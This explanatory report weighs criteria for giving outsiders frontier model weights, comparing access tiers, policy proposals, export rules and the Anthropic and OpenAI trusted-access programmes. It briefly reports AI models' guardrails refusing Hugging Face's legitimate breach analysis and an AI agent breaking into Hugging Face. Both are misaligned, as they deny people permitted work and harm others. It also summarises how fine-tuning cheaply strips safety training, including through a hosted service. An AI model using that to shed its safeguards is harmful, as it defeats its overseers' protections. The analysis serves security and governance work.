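# Who should be given frontier model weights: access tiers and the proxies used to judge trustworthiness

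## What does it mean to give someone a model's weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. According to *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), they specify how the model transforms an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable computers can copy, run and alter the model.

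The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) has three options. It can keep the weights private and sell use of the model, as most leading companies do, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Or it can give them to selected people or organisations under conditions, in which case it has to decide who should qualify. It might sort applicants into access tiers, with everyone in a tier getting the same kind of access on the same terms. Each tier needs entry criteria, and obvious ones could include wealth, a professional credential or a post at a known institution. These are all easily checked proxies for trustworthiness, which is hard to observe.

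Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each, so a copy fits on an ordinary external drive. Running the model is harder. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips, or at least $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers, though renting is often easier than buying. Weights can therefore be stolen from someone who cannot afford to run them and used by someone who can.

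### From hosted access to a full copy

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. The model stays on its provider's servers, and the user sends it text through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another). Some providers also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on a customer's examples and keep the altered version on their servers for the customer to use. Deeper access lets an outsider examine the model's internals as it runs, such as its activations (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) or its gradients (which show how a result would shift if each weight changed slightly). With the fullest access, the outsider receives a copy of the weights themselves.

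The usual terms for these depths of access come from work on outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels. Each combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of background information.

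| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Background information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send queries and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning and versions without refusal training | Minimal, such as the standing instructions the model runs under | Minor updates, or models that pose low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune on the evaluator's own data and see the probability of each output word | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Significant jumps in capability |
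| AL3, white-box | Also read and change activations, see gradients, and fine-tune towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing | Comprehensive, such as the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the results |

Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

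These levels measure how much someone can see and change, not where the weights are stored. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can provide white-box access through an API without the weights leaving its servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but lists full access to the weights themselves under the third. A policy that grants "white-box access" could therefore mean either arrangement, which makes a large difference to security.

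Limited access can still reveal a little about the weights. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and one with access to gradients and activations might even recover some of the weights. But this takes work and has to happen through a channel the developer controls. A recipient who has the weights file doesn't need to do that work or go through the developer.

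### What changes when a copy leaves the developer

Most of the evidence here comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The technical evidence applies fully to selective release, because a selected recipient can do anything to its copy that a stranger can do to a downloaded one. Selective release involves fewer holders, though, and one approved laboratory is a much smaller risk than the whole internet for as long as the copy stays in the laboratory.

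With hosted access, the provider can watch for harmful use and act on it. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so partly because the model runs on a closed system that the company oversees, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Once a copy runs on someone else's hardware, the provider can no longer monitor its use. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that decision-makers also lose track of who is using a model and for what. A contract can require a selected recipient to keep logs and share them, but the developer then relies on the recipient to report its own use accurately.

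Giving someone the weights also weakens the model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers, sit outside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users who run the model themselves can disable them. Others are built into the weights through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects a series of experiments in which researchers cheaply undid this training by fine-tuning. In one experiment, they did so to a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, so hosted access is also vulnerable, but the provider still holds the altered model and can shut it off.

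Removing harmful material from the training data seems to be a more durable safeguard than adding defences afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it ten times as effective, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A model that never learned the material is harder to turn to harmful use than one that learned to refuse. The report also finds it difficult to test how well any of these defences would hold up against a real attacker.

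When a developer gives someone a model's weights, the loss it can do least about is the ability to revoke access. A provider can close a hosted account at any time, but holders of the weights can keep running a model after its developer has withdrawn it, as Shivam observes, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. For published models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. A selected recipient may well keep a promise to delete its copy on request, but the developer cannot check from outside that no other copy remains. The recipient therefore has to stay trustworthy for as long as the copy exists.

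### Why anyone wants the weights anyway

The case for handing over weights rests on work that ordinary hosted access supports poorly, such as research on model internals. Charnock and colleagues report that, in tests on open models, white-box methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour that probing through inputs and outputs missed. Independent evaluators want such methods for the same reason. They also want a model that stays the same. A hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, and researchers then cannot repeat earlier experiments.

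Other users have data that they cannot send to another company's servers, or computers with no connection to the outside. The clearest example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 2025 it announced that its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3, whose weights OpenAI had never published (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Keating (2026) reported for Vox, in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, that a company representative had brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security (quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security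 clearances.

Some users do not want a provider to be able to refuse their requests. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the breach with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, as SAN reported in *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

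Some of these needs depend on having the weights more than others. Work on a classified, disconnected machine requires a copy on that machine. Evaluation and much research on internals may not require a copy if developers build the interfaces that Charnock and colleagues describe. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where outsiders can work on a model without taking it away, could meet some of the remaining needs. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the job, and a provider willing to relax its guardrails for a known customer might have served just as well. It is therefore worth examining why an applicant wants the weights before examining whether it is trustworthy.

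### Misuse and secure handling

A developer that gives someone a model's weights faces two risks. The first is misuse, where someone with access to the model uses it to do harm. The second is that the recipient fails at secure handling, which means keeping the weights from others for as long as the recipient has them. Secure handling can fail through a leak, where someone with authorised access releases the weights on purpose or by mistake, or through theft, where someone without authorised access takes them.

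Hurel and colleagues draw a related distinction between deliberate exploitation and unintentional compromise. They divide cases by motive, so a foreign state's theft from a careful laboratory counts as deliberate. For choosing recipients, it is more useful to ask who ends up with the model. The developer chose the recipient, knows who it is and can sue it for misuse, but if secure handling fails, the model reaches people nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to openly released ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and adds that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

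As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the same assessment. Thefts may have gone unreported, since disclosure of incidents involving frontier models remains limited, as Hurel and colleagues note. Weights have leaked, however. Those of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, a week after the company began taking researchers' requests for access.

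An honest recipient can fail to keep material secure even when nobody attacks it. Hurel and colleagues cite a July 2025 Business Insider report about an Anthropic contractor that misconfigured a folder and left it open to outsiders. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. The loss was modest, and there is no evidence that anyone used the contents maliciously. But a check of the contractor's intentions would have found nothing wrong, and if the folder had contained weights, closing it would not have recovered any copies already made.

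### Four parts of trustworthiness

"Trustworthy" therefore covers several qualities, and a recipient can have some without the others. Four matter for weights: good intent, competence, something to lose, and resistance to outside attackers.

Good intent means the recipient wants the model for its stated purpose and plans to keep the weights to itself. It is the main protection against misuse and deliberate leaks. In an organisation, everyone with access to the weights needs to have good intent, because a single employee with a grudge or a buyer can leak them.

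Competence means that the people in charge know how to look after the file and do it. They store it where few people can reach it, close accounts when staff leave and keep track of copies. Anthropic's contractor did not meet this standard.

A recipient has something to lose if a failure would seriously harm it, for example through a lawsuit, a ruined reputation or the loss of access to future models. This risk gives it a reason to pay for good security and monitor its staff. That reason is weaker if the recipient doesn't expect anyone to trace a leak back to it, and even a large penalty does little to prevent mistakes it doesn't know it is making.

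Resistance to outside attackers depends heavily on who the attackers are. A laboratory with honest staff, careful procedures and a lot to lose may stop ordinary criminals and still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that even AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and notes that private companies lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. Many recipients will have less to spend on defence than the developer, so an attacker who cannot get into the developer's servers may try a recipient's instead.

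## How have tiers of access to weights been drawn?

Access tiers can be based on the model's danger, the kind of access offered, or the recipient's qualifications. A developer might restrict a model because it scored high on a test of hacking ability, offer hosted access to everyone but the weights to only a few, or reserve the weights for laboratories that have passed a security audit. Most schemes combine these criteria, but a developer choosing between two applicants for the same model's weights can only use a rule about qualifications.

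People who design tiers of access to model weights have written at length about dangerous models and kinds of access, but much less about recipients. They often specify who qualifies with only a single adjective, such as "vetted" or "credentialed".

### Four proposals

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in September 2026, gives the most explicit rule for drawing tiers. Tier 1 holds deliberately limited models for teaching, which anyone may download. Tier 2 holds more capable models for research and development, some of which are open while others require registration and identity checks. Tier 3 holds models at or near the frontier. The public cannot download their weights, and access goes to "vetted organizations".

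To place a model, a regulator rates it from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people will use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The model's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

$$T = \max\{T_C(C),\ T_A(A),\ T_D(D),\ T_S(S)\}$$

A coding agent that rates 2 on capability, 1 on stakes and 2 on use and safety could still rate 3 on autonomy if it can work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. That rating would put it in Tier 3 even if its developer sold it as a teaching aid. A second formula caps how widely a developer may share the model. Breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone, anonymously). The cap on X falls as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and rises with demonstrated safety.

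All four inputs describe the model. This is odd, because MAIAM is meant to settle who may obtain a model and is presented in contrast to schemes that only tell developers how to release one. If two developers each gave similar weights to ten laboratories, X would presumably be the same for both, even if one set of laboratories guarded the file and the other left it on a shared drive. The description of Tier 3 does name some considerations about the recipient, including legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards. These would be sensible headings for an assessment, but none comes with a test. National AI safety institutes or a new standards body would have to write the tests.

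*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes an Access Assessment Matrix, which sets styles of access, such as chat, fine-tuning and downloading the weights, against groups of users, such as the public, research organisations, trusted evaluators and governments. A developer would consider each combination separately. It might give the weights to a government safety institute, hosted fine-tuning to trusted researchers and chat access to everyone else. The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing each style of access, and would take special care over downloads because it can't take the weights back.

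The matrix calls for a profile of each group's goals, resources, available time and skill at drawing out a model's abilities. This profile helps in estimating misuse but is a poorer guide to secure handling, since a skilled and well-funded laboratory can still misconfigure a server. Kembery and Reed criticised the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, because it restricted dangerous models to trusted parties without criteria for who counted as one. They ask companies to define "trusted third-parties" carefully but don't propose a definition themselves.

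The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, came closer to specifying who should qualify to receive weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered a clear scientific benefit, the developer could let only "credentialed researchers" download it through a verified-access programme. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the raw weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay closed.

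The proposal doesn't specify which credential would count or who would verify it. It cites two biomedical collections as precedents, UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data. Özcan and colleagues say that both select their users and hold those they approve to security standards. The proposal therefore contains two conditions, a credential and a security standard, but its rule about downloads includes only the credential.

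Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company intends to release its own models. Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. As its models approach the frontier, it expects to be more cautious and to widen access in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. Defenders, meaning people who protect computer systems and other likely targets, would get early hosted access so that they could find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders would get hosted fine-tuning, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. The public would get monitored access for a while before the company decided whether to publish the weights.

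White-box access does not require a copy of the weights, so these tiers may go from hosted access directly to open weights, with no tier in which only selected recipients get a copy. Thinking Machines has not yet explained what vetting would involve, but it has promised a more detailed framework that will include access criteria.

One likely reason these papers give little detail about recipients is that they were written mainly to argue against a simple choice between open and closed models. That argument only requires showing that intermediate options exist, but a developer reviewing applications needs details about who should receive the weights.

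### What working schemes have checked

Several developers have already had to decide who gets a copy of their model's weights. OpenAI shared its language model GPT-2 with research partners in 2019, on terms summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Google DeepMind gives out the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, through a request form (Google DeepMind, *AlphaFold 3*). Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model restrict access to it (Hugging Face, *Gated models*). A smaller developer, SAGEA, licenses some versions of its SAGE Celer 2.6 model for customers to run themselves (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card*).

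| Scheme | Who could get the weights | What the developer asked for or reviewed | What the recipient only promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 partnerships | Four research organisations, after negotiation | A set of approved uses, specific to each partner | To keep to those uses, not to pass the model on and not to use it commercially |
| AlphaFold 3 | Researchers at non-commercial organisations | Name, country, work email address, and a web page confirming that the organisation exists | To avoid commercial work, keep the weights inside the organisation and not train similar models on the output |
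| Gated repositories on Hugging Face | By default, any user who asks | Username and email address, plus any questions the model's author adds | Whatever terms the author sets |
| SAGE Celer 2.6, licensed self-hosting | Organisations, for the middle-sized model and selected cases of the largest | Deployment, security and policy, with room to consider intended use and location | To follow the use policy and keep qualified people in charge of high-impact decisions |

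In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released the model in four sizes between February and November, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse between releases. Four research partners studied the larger versions before their public release. Their agreement with OpenAI required them to report on their research every four weeks and to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement also heavily restricted OpenAI's liability but left the partners' liability unlimited.

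That gave each partner something to lose, and the regular reports let OpenAI see some of what the partner was doing. But the published summary of the agreement includes no rules for storing the model and no requirement that partners prove they deleted their copies when the agreement ended. OpenAI also offered partners a secure interface to the larger models. Sometimes this replaced a copy, so the partner had no weights to store or delete.

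OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August 2019 that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of the full 1.5-billion-parameter size, so it seems no partner had leaked one by then. This is weak evidence that the terms worked, because there were only four partners, they held the model for a matter of months, and OpenAI was planning to publish it anyway, so a thief had little to gain.

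Staged release has also gone wrong. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The access scheme for AlphaFold 3 is larger and requires much less of applicants. Google DeepMind made the code and weights available in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone may download the code, but Google decides at its sole discretion who gets the weights. On the first page of the request form, applicants state who they are and where they work. The second page has one question, on whether they intend to share the weights with colleagues, for example on a shared computing cluster. Boston University instructs its researchers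 to answer no and to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days. Neither page has a question about how the applicant will store the file or who else can log in to the machine.

These conditions make more sense as protection for a business. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the same technology to develop drugs, and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaFold 3* describes the release as a compromise between scientific and commercial needs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* apply the same non-commercial test to a model that reads DNA sequences. The test may be good at excluding competitors, but passing it is no sign that a recipient will protect the weights, since a small charity with no security team qualifies while a pharmaceutical company with an excellent one doesn't.

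AlphaFold 3 has one feature worth copying. Every file of weights contains an identifier unique to the request, and Google records who downloaded what. If a copy turned up online, Google could presumably trace it to the recipient, unless someone had found and removed the identifier. Recipients who know this have more reason to be careful.

Gates on Hugging Face vary widely because each model's author decides what to ask. By default, a user who agrees to share a username and email address gets the files immediately. An author can add questions about employer, country or purpose, and can review requests by hand. Even then, approval goes to an individual account rather than to an organisation that could be held to a security standard. An author can later cancel someone's access, but this only blocks further downloads.

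Approval for one model can also cover others. An organisation can put a group of models behind a single gate, and according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, an approved user gets access to every model in the group, "including future ones". Someone approved for a harmless model could therefore receive a more dangerous one later without another review.

Manual review doesn't guarantee clear criteria either. After Meta rejected a request for one of its gated image models, hallowheart appealed in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, giving an affiliation (the Harbin Institute of Technology), a non-commercial purpose and a promise to respect the licence, and asking whether Meta needed any more information. The applicant was evidently guessing at what would count, though one appeal can't show how Meta decides.

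Promises about use are hard to enforce once someone has the weights. The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers had used the models for military purposes. Those weights were available to almost anyone. A breach should be easier to trace when only a few named recipients have the weights, though the developer would still have to find out about it.

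SAGE Celer 2.6 is the only one of these schemes that mentions a security review. SAGEA sets access first by model size. Anyone can download the 5-billion-weight version, while organisations can apply to run the 10-billion version themselves and, in selected cases, the 27-billion version. The company may consider an applicant's intended use, the risks of its sector, where it will deploy the model, its controls against abuse and its evidence of human oversight.

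Even here, most of the detail concerns misuse. Jha and colleagues list authentication, rate limiting, logging, key management and output filtering as controls that a customer should have in production. Rate limits and output filters govern what users can get from a running model, but they don't stop an administrator from copying the weights. Authentication, logging and key management could help with that, depending on whether the customer applies them to the stored file as well as to the service. The technical card doesn't describe how the company carries out a review or what would make an applicant fail. SAGE Celer is also not a frontier model, so a thief might not try very hard to steal it.

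### Tiers in export law

The American government briefly adopted its own scheme. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

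The rule used all three ways of sorting. It used the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy for a model's danger. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the controls covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training computation is easy to measure, but MAIAM treats it as a coarse indicator whose link to capability drifts as training methods become more efficient. The rule also sorted by kind of access, covering only closed weights. A developer that had published its weights faced no new control on them, while one that wanted to send a similar model to a single foreign laboratory might have needed a licence.

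The rule sorted recipients mainly by country. Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it as requiring export licences for most countries. Its best-known part, a set of country tiers, applied to advanced chips rather than to weights, as WilmerHale's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* explains. Companies that ran data centres could also apply to become "validated end users", which BIS would approve once instead of licensing each shipment. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. A company headquartered elsewhere could get a national authorisation for specified locations, unless its country was under an American arms embargo.

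Location is easy to check, and it helps in assessing the risk that a hostile government might compel a local company to hand over what it has. But it doesn't distinguish a careful company from a careless one in the same city. The validated end user programme could have done that, because it looked at individual companies. Mayer Brown describes a "tiered security framework" for those seeking authorisation to receive the most advanced American AI technology. The programme would have been the clearest example so far of a government basing access on how well a recipient protected what it received.

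On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody found out how well it worked. The department argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). BIS said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that the controls on weights had "effectively been removed", while Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS had not specifically addressed them.

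### Do tiers matter if open weights catch up?

All these schemes face the objection that a tier only restricts people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. If another developer publishes comparable weights a few months later, everyone who failed to qualify can download those instead. The restriction has then delayed their access only briefly, while inconveniencing honest researchers and concentrating capability in fewer hands.

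OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early example. Within six months of announcing the model, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. By the time OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019, others had already released larger language models, as its *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges. OpenAI kept to its original timetable mainly to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

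In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. Özcan and colleagues saw mixed signals in later releases, up to July 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap with its open-weight model R1, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations.

Thinking Machines used similar reasoning when it published Inkling. It fine-tuned copies of the model to comply with harmful requests, tested them on biological, chemical and hacking tasks, and found them no more dangerous than models already available for download. Withholding the weights would therefore have prevented very little harm. This argument is sound for models behind the frontier, but a developer can't use it for a leading model, because no comparable model is available for download.

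Whether an open model is comparable to a restricted one depends on which ability is tested. In May 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 was ahead of it on a general benchmark. Özcan and colleagues use this example to show how one company can withhold capabilities that another releases openly, though they concede that the benchmark didn't match Anthropic's own risk tests. An open model can be better at most things but worse at the one that prompted the restriction, so a developer would need to test it on that dangerous ability before concluding that a tier is pointless.

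Defenders of tiers reply that a delay is useful because it gives the people who would have to cope with a dangerous model time to prepare. Computer security is the best example. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare before the public got the model. Thinking Machines likens this to security researchers' custom of privately warning a software company before publicising a flaw. MAIAM's case for tiers is similarly modest. It concedes that some developers will publish anyway and claims only to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

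The value of a delay depends on whether defenders can finish something useful before it ends. A software company may be able to patch a flaw in that time, but attackers can still exploit it on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. During GPT-2's nine-month delay, researchers built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use on its own, and one partner showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in that period, perhaps because the delay worked, the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or the misuse went undetected. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that they could monitor public forums but not well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers.

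The reply supports delaying publication better than it supports giving selected people the weights. Finding and patching vulnerabilities requires access to a capable model, but a developer can provide that by hosting the model. Each extra recipient also makes the delay more likely to end early, because the delay lasts only while every recipient keeps the weights secure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comparable open model will appear in six months and each recipient has a 1% chance of losing the weights in any month, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance that none loses the weights during the six months is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. With twenty recipients, it is 0.99<sup>120</sup>, or about 30%. Halving each recipient's monthly risk would raise the chance for twenty recipients to about 55%.

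On the other hand, a short gap makes the recipient's task easier, because a leak does much less harm once anyone can download an equivalent model. If that takes six months, the developer needs recipients who can protect the weights from determined attackers for six months. The weights would need protection for longer if they had abilities that open developers successfully filtered out of their own models or never matched.

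## How do developers and governments choose trusted users today?

Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give selected users fuller access to their most capable models. These programmes grant hosted access, so members never receive the weights. They matter here because they are the largest current use of trust criteria in frontier AI. Their requirements for applicants are also much more specific than those of most schemes for sharing weights, and include the number of certified staff a small firm needs.

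Members usually get a model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. Safeguards block or limit Fable in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for vetted organisations that need to work in those areas. The entry criteria are therefore mainly meant to prevent misuse. Security also matters, because someone who steals a member's login can use the model until Anthropic closes the account.

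### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic itself chose the first users of its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven launch partners would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

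In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each new member had to meet the company's security requirements, but doesn't list them. This condition was sensible, given that unauthorised people had used Mythos in April. Each member also had to maintain code on which a successful attack would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

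That estimate measures how much good a member could do with the model. It is a reasonable way to ration early access, but it has little to do with whether the member is trustworthy. A company whose software runs on hundreds of millions of machines is also an attractive target, so a developer that used the same test to decide who receives weights would tend to pick companies that determined attackers want to breach.

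Security teams can now apply for access to Mythos themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program from less capable models to Mythos and split it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements for each tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Security controls the applicant must confirm |
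|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login; API keys (passwords for programs) replaced every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences, and writing tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
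| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | All of the above, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

An organisation that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that its testers are skilled. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

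Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But to show that it has a security programme, an applicant can submit either an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which involve an outside auditor, or the cybersecurity section of its own annual report. The annual report may be a close enough substitute for hosted access, but it wouldn't be for weights, because it is the company's description of itself rather than an outsider's finding.

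Anthropic largely takes the applicant's word that the required security controls are in place, though its own systems enforce a few of them. On its developer platform, for example, a customer's workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can do this because users have to go through a service it controls. A developer that had handed over weights would need to inspect the recipient's systems to check settings and user numbers.

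An October version of the page also gave reasons an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm who the organisation is, whether its main business is defensive, and whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to provide access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Compelled access is a more serious risk with weights, because a government that seized a copy could keep it.

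Biologists apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes setting up life-science access in partnership with the US government.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak.

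OpenAI's published criteria are broader than Anthropic's. *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion, like Anthropic's estimate of the people an attack could affect, concerns the benefit of granting access.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that the company combines them with other safeguards. This is a reasonable design for a hosted model, where someone who passes the checks dishonestly still has to get past filters and monitoring. If users were given the weights, the entry checks would have to prevent much more of the misuse.

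The biology programme comes closer to testing secure handling. To join, an organisation must have a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also includes a contract under which the applicant confirms that it has:

- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it;
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate;
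- a named person responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme.

The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, so such use could cost the customer money. Government bodies are exempt from covering these costs if the law bars them from agreeing to do so. False answers on the form are a material breach of contract, though OpenAI would first have to discover that they were false.

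OpenAI has also offered a less restricted version of its services to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls, among other factors. An existing contract makes an institution easier to identify and sue, but requiring one limits access to paying customers.

The table below sorts the companies' main criteria by what they check.

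| What the criterion checks | Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes | OpenAI's programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie for individuals; legal name, address and registration number for organisations | Identity verification; for biology, also authority to apply for the organisation |
| Employer | Only organisations can enter the top two tiers, and they can add only members of the team named in the application | Organisational affiliation for biology; an existing service agreement for special life-science access |
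| Sector | Critical software or infrastructure for Glasswing; extra caution about suppliers to the military, intelligence agencies and police | Whether the applicant works for a government; a life-science mission for biology |
| Purpose | A description of the security work; advance authorisation for attack tests | The intended use; for biology, research that fits the institution's mission |
| Nationality | No general bar, but Anthropic weighs the legal environment and the risk of compelled access | Not among the main factors OpenAI names |
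| Security controls | Stricter in each tier, mostly confirmed by the applicant | For biology, insider controls confirmed by the applicant |

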